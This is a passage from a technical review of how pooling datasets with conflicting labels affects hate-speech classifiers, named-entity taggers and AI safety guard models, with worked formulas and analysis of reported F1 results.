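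The models may also have learned less about DEAP than their scores suggest. Its test set has 746 hateful tweets and 21 harmless ones, so a classifier that flagged every tweet would score 49.3. TimeLMs scored 9.8 after training on its best single dataset and 49.3 after training on the small sample. From that sample, it may have learned little more than that tweets on this topic are hateful, which was true of 97% of the DEAP tweets in the pool. It scored 68.0 after training on the full pool, so with more data it did learn some of the difference between hateful and harmless tweets.

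The size control has another weakness, which is that Antypas and Camacho-Collados gave the small sample equal numbers of hateful and harmless tweets, unlike the single datasets. Some of its advantage could come from balance rather than variety. They also built a new test set of 171 tweets, on which the small sample beat the full pool for all four models. This supports their view that balance matters, but only 20 of those tweets were hateful and one expert labelled them all.

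Pooling did lower BERT's score on at least one dataset, HTPO, which contains tweets about candidates in the 2020 US presidential election. BERT scored 73.5 on the HTPO test set after training on HTPO alone and 60.5 after training on the full pool, which included the same HTPO training tweets. The test set has only 59 hateful tweets, so the size of the drop is uncertain. A drop would make sense if HTPO counts attacks on politicians as hate and most of the other sources count only attacks on ethnic, religious or similar groups.

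These results are compatible with the finding that the datasets' definitions conflict. The test sets come from the same sources as the training data, so a pooled classifier scores well if it predicts how each source would label its own tweets. The formula for pooled labels implies that it can do this without a consistent definition of hate. The careful mapping also removed some of the worst conflicts before training, including the one over Davidson's offensive tweets.

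Pooling also fills gaps in coverage. In a second experiment, Antypas and Camacho-Collados kept the target of each hateful tweet, grouping 44 original categories into six. After training only on HateXplain, which has examples of every category, TimeLMs recognised no hate against disabled people, probably because the training data had only 21 such tweets. When trained on the pooled data, it had an F1 of 74.2 on that category. A developer can get this benefit without reducing the categories to a yes or no.

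### Does a classifier follow its dataset's definition?

Comparing definitions is useful only if classifiers learn them. Khurana and colleagues used a procedure called *DEFVERIFY* to check whether a classifier has learned its dataset's definition, and applied it to classifiers each trained on a single dataset.

The first step breaks the written definition into parts. These include which groups can be targets, whether dominant groups such as men count as targets, and whether the definition covers slurs, stereotypes or incitement to violence. Each part is marked as included, excluded or not mentioned.

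The second step tests the trained classifier on short, clear sentences that isolate each part of a definition. Khurana and colleagues started from HateCheck, a set of 2,968 test sentences. They recorded which parts of a definition each sentence involves and added insults to dominant groups and offensive sentences that are not hate speech. The correct answer can then depend on the definition, so an insult to men should be hateful under one definition but not under another. Because the sentences are easy, the researchers expected at least 80% accuracy on anything that a definition clearly includes or excludes.

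When a classifier misses that mark, the third step is a keyword search of its training data for a likely cause.

Most of the six datasets tested produced classifiers that failed to reflect parts of the datasets' definitions. The Measuring Hate Speech corpus counts hate against men as hate speech, but its classifier mostly failed to recognise it. Of the 528 training examples that mention men, only 120 were labelled "hate". The Waseem–Hovy classifier did badly on racism, and the word "black" appears in only 64 of its training tweets, 11 of them labelled racist. The classifier for the Dynamically Generated Hate Speech dataset did well on most parts of its definition but flagged attacks on white people, which the definition excludes. Many of its training examples that mention white people express white supremacy, and the classifier may have learned to associate these mentions with hate.

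Some of these failures may come from the test sentences, which don't resemble tweets. The best classifier learned from sentences that people wrote for a dataset, and some of the people who built that dataset also built HateCheck. The results still suggest that developers can't rely on definitions to choose which datasets to pool. Khurana and colleagues also tested each classifier on the other datasets, and classifiers whose datasets had similar definitions did not tend to do better on each other's hateful texts.

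The same classifier can also score very differently when the definition used for labeling changes. In *Harmful Language Datasets*, Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2023) had crowd workers relabel texts from the Davidson, TRAC and Kaggle datasets under five definitions. A classifier trained on Davidson's offensive tweets matched the original labels on 63% of the TRAC comments. It matched the new labels on 83% under a definition of toxicity and 59% under a definition of hate speech.

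However, the workers often disagreed, so the definitions alone do not explain these differences. Even under the two definitions with the most consistent results, Krippendorff's alpha (a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) stayed below 0.5. Agreement on Davidson's hate-speech texts was steadier when the workers labelled them for toxicity than for hate speech, the concept behind the original labels.

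### How unmarked names become false negatives

Research on named-entity recognition isolates the problem of scope gaps. The task is to find names in a text and tag each with a type, such as person or place. Every other word gets the tag O, for "outside". Annotators usually mark only the types their project needs, so one biomedical corpus has tags for genes and another for chemicals. A chemical in the gene corpus gets the tag O, just like an ordinary word.

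Take the sentence "John lives in Texas" from a corpus with tags for people but not places. The annotators' tags are person, O, O, O. A typical tagger gives every possible sequence of tags y a positive score S(y), and training minimises

−log [ S(y*) / Σ_y S(y) ],

where y* is the annotators' sequence. Suppose the tagger has already learned from another corpus that Texas is a place, so it gives a high score to the sequence person, O, O, place. That score adds to the sum in the denominator but not to the numerator, so the loss goes up. Training then lowers the score, and the tagger becomes less likely to recognise Texas next time. The same thing happens with every place name in the corpus.

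If four corpora of equal size each annotate a different entity type, about a quarter of the place names in the merged data have the right tag and the rest are tagged O, meaning "not an entity". A tagger that can't distinguish the corpora therefore learns to favour O.

Huang and colleagues tested two repairs, which both rely on developers knowing which types each corpus covers. In a corpus without place tags, O means only "not a person", so "place" is a possible tag for Texas. The first repair accepts either O or "place" by adding the scores of all sequences consistent with the corpus's tags to the numerator. The second removes the alternative sequences from the denominator, so the tagger gets neither a penalty nor a reward for preferring "place".

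To see the difference, suppose the tagger scores the word "Texas" 1 for O, 1 for person and 3 for place.

| Training loss | Calculation | Loss | Effect of a higher score for "place" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain merging | −log(1/5) | 1.61 | Loss rises |
| Accept either tag | −log(4/5) | 0.22 | Loss falls |
| Ignore the unmarked type | −log(1/2) | 0.69 | No change |

Most words tagged O really are ordinary words, but a loss that accepts either tag rewards the tagger as much for calling "lives" a place as for calling it O. Huang and colleagues therefore expected the other fix to work better.

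They tested the taggers on corpora in which annotators had marked several types at once. Three were biomedical, with training data from five separate corpora. The fourth was CoNLL 2003, a news corpus that they split into four parts, keeping one type of tag in each. The table gives F1 scores, with the last column for the method that trained a separate output layer for each corpus and combined the predictions by rule.

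| Test corpus | Plain merging | Accept either tag | Ignore the unmarked type | Separate outputs, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC5CDR | 42.7 | 70.2 | 73.8 | 63.6 |
| BioNLP13CG | 37.5 | 67.7 | 69.7 | 61.0 |
| BioNLP11ID | 23.6 | 53.2 | 52.7 | 50.4 |
| CoNLL 2003 | 1.6 | 80.1 | 84.8 | 83.9 |

Taggers trained on plainly merged corpora failed almost entirely by missing names. On CoNLL, 97.8% of the names the tagger marked were correct, but it found only 0.8% of the names in the text. On BC5CDR, 93.7% were correct, and it found 27.6%. The CoNLL tagger may still have learned what names look like, since it recovered surprisingly well when Huang and colleagues gave it a small number of fully marked sentences.

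In *Partially-Typed NER Datasets Integration*, Zhi, Liu and colleagues (2020) asked whether partial tags could be as useful as full ones. They divided one biomedical corpus into three, four or five parts and kept a different type of tag in each. They trained with the loss that accepts either tag and compared the result with training on every tag in the whole corpus.

| Parts | Plain merging (F1) | Accept either tag (F1) | All tags present (F1) |
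|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30.16 | 75.58 | 75.47 |
| 4 | 22.74 | 73.83 | 74.96 |
| 5 | 16.89 | 73.00 | 74.75 |

Plain merging got worse as the number of parts grew, as expected when a smaller share of each type has its correct tag. Training with the repaired loss stayed within two points of training on full annotation, even with five parts, when only about a fifth of the tags were available.

Zhi and colleagues also proved why this can work. Let E_i be the share of sentences in which the tagger makes a mistake on the types that corpus i covers, and let E be the share with any mistake at all. For N corpora,

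(1/N) Σ_i E_i ≤ E ≤ Σ_i E_i.

A sentence contains a mistake exactly when at least one corpus's types are wrong, so the overall error is between the average of the separate errors and their sum. With three corpora and an error of 4% on each, the overall error is between 4% and 12%. Reducing the errors that can be measured on each corpus therefore limits the errors on the full task.

The theorem assumes that every sentence has one correct set of tags and that the corpora together determine it. This holds for scope gaps but not for boundary conflicts. Huang and colleagues give the example of one corpus that marks only for-profit companies as organisations and another that marks every formal group. The first corpus's annotators chose to tag charities O, and neither repair can reconcile that choice with the second corpus. Zhi and colleagues likewise leave conflicting guidelines to future work,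 and their experiment avoids such conflicts by taking every part from the same corpus.

### Biases that recur in both fields

Missed positives are the most predictable error. Antypas and Camacho-Collados report that a hate-speech classifier trained on a dataset covering only racism and sexism missed a tweet with a homophobic slur, while their classifier trained on pooled datasets caught it. Pooling helped because other sources supplied enough labelled examples. In the entity experiments, unmarked examples outnumbered marked ones, and merging made the tagger worse.

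The errors that a plain merge causes in entity taggers are almost always missed names, because the only false label is O (not an entity). Hate-speech pools can also produce false positives, when "offensive" is merged into "hate". One pool can have both problems, so a classifier might flag harmless swearing and miss hate against a group that few sources cover, while the total number of flags looks about right.

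Taggers trained on plainly merged corpora found 27.6% of the names in BC5CDR but only 0.8% in CoNLL. Differences in topic and style may explain the gap. The biomedical corpora cover different subjects, so a tagger could learn to mark chemicals in text that resembles the chemical corpus. The CoNLL parts came from a random split, so nothing in a sentence showed which tags it should have. This explanation is untested, since the two experiments also differ in other ways. DEAP is a similar case in hate speech, because its topic alone was nearly enough to predict the label.

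Test sets can hide these problems when they follow the same annotation rules as the training data. If a test corpus has no tags for places, a tagger that finds Texas is scored as making an error, while one that misses it loses no points. Huang and colleagues could measure the damage only because their test corpora had several entity types marked.

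## What do guard models trained on pooled safety data show?

Pooling datasets adds new topics and writing styles along with conflicting labels, and developers often change the base model at the same time. A guard's score is therefore weak evidence about the effect of merged labels unless researchers kept everything else the same. No published study appears to have done so completely, though several come close in some respects. These studies suggest that a single binary verdict reduces accuracy when policies differ, but the evidence that conflicting training labels cause the loss is much weaker.

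### How Qwen3Guard marks texts as "controversial"

The Qwen team trained Qwen3Guard on more than 1.19 million examples. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, several Qwen models voted on labels for the unlabelled data, and the resulting labels had an F1 above 0.9 against human labels on a validation set. The team wrote its own safety policy, so Qwen3Guard is not a clean example of training on datasets with conflicting definitions of harm.

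Few of the examples were clearly controversial, so the team created that label from disagreement between models. It split the training data in half and trained two models on the first half, using different proportions of safe and unsafe examples to make one stricter. Both models then labelled the second half. Any text they labelled differently became "controversial". The team then swapped the halves and repeated the process. Finally, it used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to help correct labelling errors.

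A guard's strictness depends on the mix of its training data. In early experiments, the team started with equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples, then doubled the ratio of safe to unsafe. The guard became more permissive and changed its label for some borderline texts from "unsafe" to "safe".

The formula for pooled labels predicts the same effect. If a text has the score p and every safe row now counts k times, the new score is

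p / (p + k(1 − p)),

which is above 0.5 only if p is above k/(k + 1). Doubling the safe rows therefore raises the effective threshold from 1/2 to 2/3, and doubling the unsafe rows lowers it to 1/3. Two models trained in these two ways would disagree about every text with an original score between 1/3 and 2/3. (The Qwen team chose its actual proportions by testing models on a validation set.)

So the ratio of safe to unsafe examples is partly a policy decision, even if a developer sees it as data balancing. Adding a source with many correctly labelled safe prompts could make a guard pass borderline texts that it used to flag. In the formula, this happens only if the new prompts resemble the borderline texts, but a real guard may generalise from less similar prompts.

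The team describes its strict model, which tends to predict "unsafe", as trained on extra safe examples, and its loose model as trained on extra unsafe ones. According to its own early experiments, it should be the other way round. The most likely explanation is that someone swapped the two recipes when writing them down. This wouldn't change which texts are labelled controversial, because that depends only on whether the two models disagree.

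The formula also implies that the label would catch some policy conflicts and miss others. In the earlier example with three sources, prompts that A labels safe and the other two label unsafe score 0.40, which is between 1/3 and 2/3, so the label would catch them. Prompts that only B labels unsafe score 0.30, so both models would classify them as safe and the label would miss the conflict. If a prompt's style reveals its source, its score can move to 0.03 or 0.91, and the two models would then agree on a verdict that another source's annotators would reject.

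The "controversial" label can also reflect the model's uncertainty. On RTP-LX, a multilingual benchmark of harmful prompts, the largest Qwen3Guard had an F1 of 74.8 in English when "controversial" counted as safe and 92.1 when it counted as unsafe. In Arabic, the same change raised F1 from 43.5 to 88.4. The guard's predictions are probably less certain in Arabic, so it labels more harmful prompts "controversial", since policies seem unlikely to disagree so much more about Arabic prompts. The prompts themselves may also differ between languages.

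### One guard, several policies

The Qwen team tested the new "controversial" label by training the 4-billion-parameter guard with and without it. The table shows F1 on seven of the 14 English benchmarks. "Controversial" counts as unsafe under the strict reading and as safe under the loose one.

| Benchmark | Two labels | Three labels, strict | Three labels, loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat (prompts) | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 |
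| OpenAI Moderation (prompts) | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| Aegis (prompts) | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 |
| Aegis 2.0 (prompts) | 86.6 | 86.0 | 81.3 |
| WildGuardMix (prompts) | 87.7 | 88.5 | 84.5 |
| SafeRLHF (responses) | 67.9 | 70.0 | 63.2 |
| Think (reasoning and responses) | 77.1 | 82.5 | 78.3 |

On the first three benchmarks, the two-label guard scores between the two readings. It is about 10 points below the loose reading on ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation, and about 5 points below the strict reading on Aegis. Neither reading is best on every benchmark, since always choosing the strict one would lose 14.7 points on ToxicChat and always choosing the loose one would lose 15.6 on Aegis.

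The two-label guard scored between the two readings on seven of the 14 benchmarks, above both on three, below both on two, and level with one of them on the other two. It beat both readings on Aegis 2.0, whose labelling policy is close to that of Aegis. This result is a reason not to assume that the guard will always score between the two readings.

The comparison also makes the three-label guard look slightly better than it is. The Qwen team scores it twice on each benchmark and counts the better result, a choice a developer can make only by knowing which policy applies. Adjusting the two-label guard's threshold for each benchmark might achieve some of the same gain without a third label, but the ablation does not test this.

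This is good evidence that one threshold cannot serve several policies. But the team never varied how much the training labels conflicted, so it is not evidence that merging the labels gave the guard a strictness between that of the policies. A guard trained on perfectly consistent labels from one moderately strict policy could be just as strict.

Other guards in the same evaluation also score unevenly across benchmarks. WildGuard had an F1 of 89.4 on Aegis and 72.1 on OpenAI Moderation, while Llama Guard 3, a later version of Meta's guard, did better on OpenAI Moderation (79.5) than on Aegis (71.5). Any guard that applies a fixed definition of harm will do worse on a benchmark that uses a different one, whether or not its training labels were consistent.

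### GuardZoo and the case for specialist guards

*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* removes the conflicting source labels before training. Its benchmark, GuardZoo, contains 32,460 samples from nine datasets, including 9,219 from Aegis 2.0 and 6,939 from WildGuardMix, and aligns their categories in a single list of 15. Three of the datasets concern AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions.

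Three language models from different companies (Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku) first labelled every sample. The researchers accepted a label only if all three models agreed on both the verdict and the categories, which settled 20,133 samples. Human annotators decided the other 12,327, or 38%. The models disagreed about safety less often than that, because samples also went to the annotators when the models agreed that a text was unsafe but chose different categories. About 35% of the unsafe samples belong to more than one category.

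The RouteGuard paper argues that a single guard suffers from "task interference" because different threats need different decision boundaries, which are hard to fit into one model. RouteGuard instead uses five small expert guards, which cover agent safety, cybersecurity, physical harm, non-violent misconduct and social risks. A separate router model decides which experts should read a text, and can also pass it without consulting any.

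The researchers kept all the ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation samples out of training to test how well the guards generalise. The table gives F1 for the unsafe class on new samples from the training sources and on the two held-out sources. The last column shows how well each guard identified the categories of unsafe texts, with its decisions pooled across categories.

| Guard | Unsafe F1, training sources | Unsafe F1, held-out sources | Category F1, held-out sources |
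|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-4B, single | 91.38 | 46.43 | 34.59 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, single | 91.26 | 36.94 | 23.08 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, single | 90.46 | 66.11 | 46.38 |
| ShieldGemma-9B, single | 90.88 | 65.64 | 44.25 |
| RouteGuard-4B | 91.45 | 66.05 | 53.08 |
| RouteGuard-8B | 91.48 | 66.33 | 53.00 |

Routing hardly improves the binary verdict on the training sources. The gain at 8B was 0.22 points, and at the smallest size RouteGuard scored lower than the single Qwen3Guard (88.67 against 89.81). The researchers acknowledge that RouteGuard's main advantage is identifying categories.

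Routing's held-out results look much better when compared with Qwen3Guard's. The single 8B model lost more than 54 points, and most of its errors were missed harm. Its accuracy was still 81% because most of the held-out samples are safe. Together, the accuracy and F1 figures for the different guards imply that it caught at most about 35% of the unsafe samples.

But Llama Guard 3 is also a single model trained on the same data, and it scored within a quarter of a point of RouteGuard. If fitting several threats into one model caused the collapse, Llama Guard 3 should have collapsed too. Conflicting source labels can't explain the collapse either, because the researchers trained and tested every guard on new labels.

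Fine-tuning may have weakened some of what Qwen3Guard had already learned. Before it, the 8B model had an F1 of 82.8 on ToxicChat and 81.3 on OpenAI Moderation in the Qwen team's tests, using the loose reading. Those tests used the original labels, so the scores are not directly comparable with results on GuardZoo's relabelled samples. Running the original guard on the relabelled samples would be a simple way to check whether fine-tuning made it worse.

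The best evidence for interference comes from comparing the separate experts with a single guard. On agent safety, the smallest expert had a category F1 of 94.4, while a single guard of the same size had 80.6. On physical harm, the scores were 78.6 and 73.1. But the single guard did slightly better on non-violent misconduct, and at 8B it also beat the expert on social risks, by 74.2 to 71.8. If decision boundaries conflicted in general, the experts' advantage would probably have been more even.

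Agent safety may be a special case because the texts look so different. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 cases from WildGuardMix, Aegis 2.0, BeaverTails and ToxicChat and rewrote each one in other formats, such as a longer conversation or a record of an agent's actions, while keeping its label. They then trained a small Qwen3Guard to treat the different versions of a case alike. Its F1 on an unfamiliar benchmark of agent records rose by 56.57 points, while its scores on ordinary prompts and responses hardly changed. The training method also included other changes, so the new formats may not account for the whole gain. Still, a guard can clearly fail on a new dataset for reasons unrelated to the definition of harm.

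Some of RouteGuard's advantage may also come from having several models. In one test, five general guards that differed only in their random training seed replaced the five specialists. With the smallest router, a pair of general guards slightly outperformed the specialists on macro category F1 (the plain average over categories), but the specialists did better with a 4B router.

In another test, the researchers introduced the five threat areas one at a time. Single guards lost much of their ability to identify earlier categories, while RouteGuard kept more of it. However, RouteGuard's router received a fresh 20% sample from all the areas at each step, so it could retrain on earlier ones, while the single guards appear to have trained only on the new area.

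GuardZoo is well suited to studying merged labels because each text has both an original label and a new one. Training the same guard separately on each set of labels would show the effect of relabelling, but GuardZoo reports results only for the new labels.

### What GuardEval's scores can show

In *A Multi-Perspective Benchmark and Moderation Model for Evaluating Safety and Adversarial Robustness* (2026), Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues built GuardEval, a much more varied pool of 131,708 prompts and 47,291 responses from 13 datasets. It has 23 broad harm categories and 106 narrower ones. Besides familiar safety datasets, it includes social-media hate speech, medical safety questions and judgements about social norms. The researchers used it to train GGuard, a guard model based on Google's Gemma 3 12B.

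The merging rule was cautious and labeled a text unsafe if any source dataset did. It can rarely repair gaps in a source's scope, because the average overlap between sources is only 0.23% and almost all texts therefore have just one original label. If a text contains a harm that its source never covered, it stays labeled "safe".

Machlovi and colleagues used a majority vote among the original label, OpenAI's moderation model and Llama Guard to label very ambiguous texts and duplicates whose labels conflicted. Three votes between two possible verdicts can't tie, so a text could be removed only if the votes disagreed about its category. OpenAI's model and Llama Guard were also baselines in the evaluation, which could give them an advantage on the texts they helped label, though these were a small part of the data.

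Some of the examples that Machlovi and colleagues print still have conflicting labels. A request for the home address of Amazon's chief executive is labelled safe, while a very similar request about the head of another company is labelled unsafe. The first comes from BeaverTails, which labels each prompt and answer as a pair and can count the pair as safe because the answer is harmless. The prompt's safe label may therefore have been meant for the pair.

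Two other examples come from Aegis 2.0, and both have the category "Needs Caution". A request for links to support the idea that vaccines cause autism is labelled safe, while a request for a dictionary of terms related to domestic violence is labelled unsafe. It is hard to think of a labelling policy meant to produce this result. These are a few chosen examples, so they don't show how common such conflicts are.

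GGuard's headline macro-F1 is 0.832, compared with 0.64 for OpenAI's moderation model and 0.61 for Llama Guard. However, the detailed results give GGuard a macro-F1 of 0.776 on prompts and 0.729 on responses. The headline figure is close to GGuard's F1 of 0.828 on unsafe prompts alone. If the OpenAI figure is a true macro average, GGuard's lead on prompts is about 0.14 rather than 0.19.

GGuard's errors also go in opposite directions for prompts and responses.

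| Task | Unsafe texts caught | Safe texts passed | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 85.8% | 68.5% | 0.776 |
| Responses | 46.2% | 94.8% | 0.729 |

The guard flags almost a third of safe prompts but misses more than half of harmful responses. Any overall measure of strictness would not show this contrast. Different labelling policies for prompts and responses could explain it, as could the smaller number of responses or their different sources. Machlovi and colleagues did not test these explanations.

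WildGuard's baseline result on GuardEval looks suspicious. Its macro-F1 was 0.889 on its own test set but only 0.278 on GuardEval's prompts. About 60% of those prompts are unsafe, so a guard that labeled every prompt safe would score about 0.29. A difference in policy is unlikely to make a working guard do worse than that, especially since WildGuardMix is one of GuardEval's sources. A problem with the input format or with reading the guard's output seems more likely.

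To measure the benefit of the pool, Machlovi and colleagues also fine-tuned several general language models on it. Most improved, including Llama 3.1 8B, which rose from 0.39 to 0.875 on WildGuardMix prompts. But Phi-4 fell from 0.86 to 0.714 on the same prompts and from 0.76 to 0.653 on BeaverTails prompts. All four benchmarks in this test are sources in the pool, so an improvement shows only that a model learned to predict those sources' labels.

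Results were closer on datasets outside the pool. GGuard averaged 0.782 over five of them, against 0.703 for OpenAI's model and 0.66 for Llama Guard. It led on two and trailed one of the other models on the remaining three. The hate-speech part of the pool draws on more than 60 earlier datasets, so some of the test material may not have been entirely new to GGuard.

In GGuard's fairness results, the false-alarm rate was 45 to 49 percentage points higher for texts mentioning Black or Muslim identities than for texts mentioning nonbinary gender, and 36 to 38 points higher for Middle Eastern and LGBTQ+ identities. Differences in missed harm were much smaller. The guard seems to have learned to treat the mention of certain groups as a sign of harm, which one couldn't infer from its 23 category names. It could easily have learned this from hate-speech datasets if most of their examples about a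 group were hateful. Some of the bias could also have come from Gemma 3.

GGuard's scores were also overconfident. Machlovi and colleagues corrected them by dividing the log-odds by about 3, which turns a score of 0.95 into roughly 0.73. This cut the average gap between the guard's scores and how often it was right from 0.120 to 0.055. Readers can't treat a raw score from a guard like this as the share of sources that would call a text unsafe, although the formula for pooled labels predicts that the score would equal that share under ideal training.

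Machlovi and colleagues conclude that finer categories are necessary for robust moderation. Their experiments don't test this, because they never trained GGuard on the same texts with only the binary labels.

### Same texts, different labels

The two Aegis papers contain some of the most useful evidence about labels because they changed the labels or the list of categories while keeping the training texts largely the same. In the first paper, Ghosh and colleagues found that the defensive version of Llama Guard scored 0.09 higher than the permissive one on the Aegis test set, where "Needs Caution" counts as unsafe.

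That difference is about what the change in policy should produce. The test set has 639 unsafe texts, 412 safe ones and 148 marked "Needs Caution". A guard that applied the permissive policy perfectly would miss all 148 and make no other errors. Its F1 would be

2 × 639 / (2 × 639 + 148) = 0.90.

A perfect defensive guard would score 1, so the policy alone accounts for a gap of 0.10. The permissive guard may have been just as good at the task it learned.

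For Aegis 2.0, Ghosh and colleagues found that incorrect response labels, created by copying each conversation's label to its response, cut F1 on responses by about a third. Prompt scores changed much less, falling from 0.816 to 0.787 on WildGuardMix and rising from 0.789 to 0.793 on OpenAI Moderation.

This is the clearest demonstration that systematic label errors can ruin a guard even when the training texts are unchanged. The size of the effect is less certain, because Ghosh and colleagues chose the language models that supplied the separate labels partly for their agreement with WildGuard. Both response benchmarks, WildGuardMix and XSTest (which tests for exaggerated caution), also use labels from the WildGuard team, so some of the improvement could come from moving closer to WildGuard's policy.

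The same experiments tested nine additional harm categories, such as malware, fraud and unauthorised advice. Listing them in the guard's instructions raised F1 from 0.816 to 0.833 on WildGuardMix prompts and from 0.789 to 0.847 on XSTest responses, but F1 fell from 0.789 to 0.759 on OpenAI Moderation. Ghosh and colleagues attribute the gains to WildGuardMix containing many of these narrower risks. OpenAI's taxonomy omits most of them, which could explain the loss.

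None of these experiments varied how often the labels in a pool conflict. Each of the two versions of Llama Guard learned from a consistent rule. The copied response labels were wrong for a particular reason, and both sets came from one dataset. The earlier relabelling of WildGuardMix in *Paved with True Intents* also kept the texts the same, but it mixed policy changes with corrections of ordinary mistakes.

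### The missing experiment

In the missing experiment, annotators would label one collection of texts under two written policies, A and B. Researchers would then train the same base model several times on those texts, changing the share that carry B's label and keeping everything else fixed, including the order of the texts and the number of training steps.

Suppose the policies disagree on 15% of the texts. If a random 40% of rows carry B's label, 6% of all labels differ from A's, and the formula predicts that the guard will still follow A. If B's share rises to 60% and 9% of all labels differ from A's, the guard should follow B on every kind of disputed text. Its error rate by A's standard would jump from about zero to 15%. A real guard would probably change more gradually, and plotting its error rate against B's share would show how closely it follows the formula.

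To separate the effect of policy conflict from that of ordinary noise, researchers could train a control guard on A's labels with a random 9% flipped. It would train on the same texts, with the same number of labels that differ from A's, but those labels would be spread over all kinds of text. If the control stayed close to A while the guard trained on the merged labels switched to B, the cause would be where the differing labels fall.

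Another version would assign the policies by style, for example by giving B's label to all the short prompts and A's to the long ones. To test whether the guard had learned this split, researchers could write the same question at both lengths and see whether the verdict changed. In every version, they should report results for disputed and undisputed texts separately, because the 85% of texts on which the policies agree could otherwise hide most of the effect.

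The "Needs Caution" texts in Aegis would make a first test easy, since each already has two labels, one from the defensive mapping and one from the permissive mapping. Researchers would only have to mix the two mappings within one training set. This would test a conflict over just one middle grade, so a fuller test would still need two policies that each flag texts the other allows.

The fuller version could follow research on image guards. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) uses 1,908 pairs of training rows. Both rows in a pair have the same image and risk category, but one policy blocks the image and the other allows it. The guard sees the policy each time, so the labels don't conflict. If researchers removed the policy text, every image would have one "block" label and one "allow" label, and the best possible score would be 0.5 for every image. Adding images on which the policies agree would reduce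 the conflict to a realistic level.

*LPG* (2026) also keeps the texts fixed, but changes the policy only at test time. For each unsafe text, the researchers deleted the rule it broke, so the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a general language model, changed its verdict in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, which is trained to follow policies that users supply, did so in only 36%. This suggests that a guard can keep applying a harm concept from training after the corresponding rule is deleted, though the experiment did not test merged labels.

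## How can a test show that a guard has learned a mixture of policies?

The missing experiment requires control over training, and a team with a finished guard can only test the model it has. Developers usually run the guard on several public benchmarks, each labelled under its own policy, compute an F1 score for each benchmark and average the scores. This method hides whether the guard has learned a mixture of policies.

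Precision is the share of flagged texts that the benchmark labels unsafe. Recall is the share of unsafe texts that the guard flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which *RePolicy* (2026), a paper on guards for AI agents, writes as

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP counts unsafe texts flagged, FP safe texts flagged and FN unsafe texts missed.

A guard can have a high average score across these benchmarks without applying a definition of harm that anyone chose. It can apply a compromise between the benchmarks' policies, or identify each benchmark by its style and apply that benchmark's policy.

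### What the average leaves out

The English prompt results in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* show how much an average can hide. The table gives F1 on three of the seven benchmarks and the average over all seven. Only strict mode counts "Controversial" texts as unsafe.

| Guard | ToxicChat | OpenAI Moderation | Aegis | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B, better mode for each benchmark | 82.8 | 81.3 | 91.4 | 90.0 |
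| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict throughout | 68.9 | 68.8 | 91.4 | 86.2 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, loose throughout | 82.8 | 81.3 | 76.0 | 86.3 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen-7B | 71.5 | 74.1 | 90.3 | 87.0 |

The strict and loose modes have almost the same average, although they differ by 14 points on ToxicChat and by 15 points in the other direction on Aegis. The averages alone would make the choice of mode seem almost irrelevant.

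The ranking also depends on that choice. The Qwen team reports a score of 90.0 and states that it picked the better mode for each benchmark. That figure is relevant to a developer who knows which policy applies and can set the mode to match. With one mode throughout, Qwen3Guard ranks below PolyGuard-Qwen-7B, a single-mode guard from another team.

Two of the seven benchmarks, SimpleSafetyTests and the HarmBench prompts, can't measure false alarms because they contain no safe items, according to the counts in *Granite Guardian* (2024), which describes IBM's guard models. A guard that flagged everything would score 100 on both. On the other five benchmarks, strict mode averages 80.8, loose mode 81.6 and PolyGuard-Qwen-7B 82.1.

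Averaging also requires deciding how much each policy counts. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison Artificial Analysis made in partnership with NVIDIA, gives three datasets equal weight. ToxicChat supplies 5,083 of the 7,232 prompts, so pooling the prompts would have given its policy 70% of the weight instead of a third.

### Why a low F1 may not mean a policy mismatch

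F1 depends on how many of a benchmark's texts are unsafe. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for AI agents, points out that a program that always answers "unsafe" gets

F1 = 2p / (1 + p),

where p is the share of unsafe items. On one benchmark this came to 0.69, ahead of five real models.

The next table applies the formula to the counts in *Granite Guardian*. The last column shows a hypothetical guard that catches 90% of unsafe prompts and flags 10% of safe ones on every benchmark.

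| Benchmark | Unsafe prompts | F1, always "unsafe" | F1, same error rates everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 233 of 359 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 522 of 1,680 | 0.47 | 0.85 |
| ToxicChat | 362 of 2,853 | 0.23 | 0.70 |

The hypothetical guard makes the same errors at the same rates throughout, yet its F1 varies by 22 points.

This matters for WildGuard-7B, whose F1 falls from 89.4 on Aegis to 72.1 on OpenAI Moderation. The Qwen team plotted its precision and recall and concluded that it fits Aegis well but is too restrictive for OpenAI Moderation. WildGuard does seem to over-flag on OpenAI Moderation, because if it catches at least 90% of the unsafe texts there, an F1 of 72.1 means it also flags between 27% and 35% of the safe ones.

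The contrast with Aegis is less certain. A guard that caught 95% of unsafe texts and flagged 31% of safe ones on both benchmarks would have F1 scores of about 0.90 and 0.72, almost exactly the same as WildGuard's. Its precision would also fall from 0.85 to 0.58, so a plot of precision and recall can't show whether WildGuard behaves differently on the two benchmarks.

Llama Guard 3 provides better evidence of a mismatch. Its F1 score is lower on Aegis than on OpenAI Moderation, even though Aegis has a larger share of unsafe texts, which would raise F1 if error rates stayed the same. Its error rates must therefore be worse by Aegis's labels, probably because it passes texts that Aegis counts as unsafe.

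Developers can avoid this ambiguity by reporting both recall and the share of safe texts flagged on each benchmark. Artificial Analysis provides the same information by reporting recall and specificity, which is the share of safe texts that a guard passes.

### Whose definition of harm should count?

The results also depend on which policy the guard applies during the test and which policy supplies the correct answers. *Granite Guardian* uses a shared binary label, so a text counts as harmful if its benchmark labels it unsafe under the benchmark's own taxonomy, whatever taxonomy the guard uses. This is simple, but it merges incompatible taxonomies in the test data, which is the same problem the training data has.

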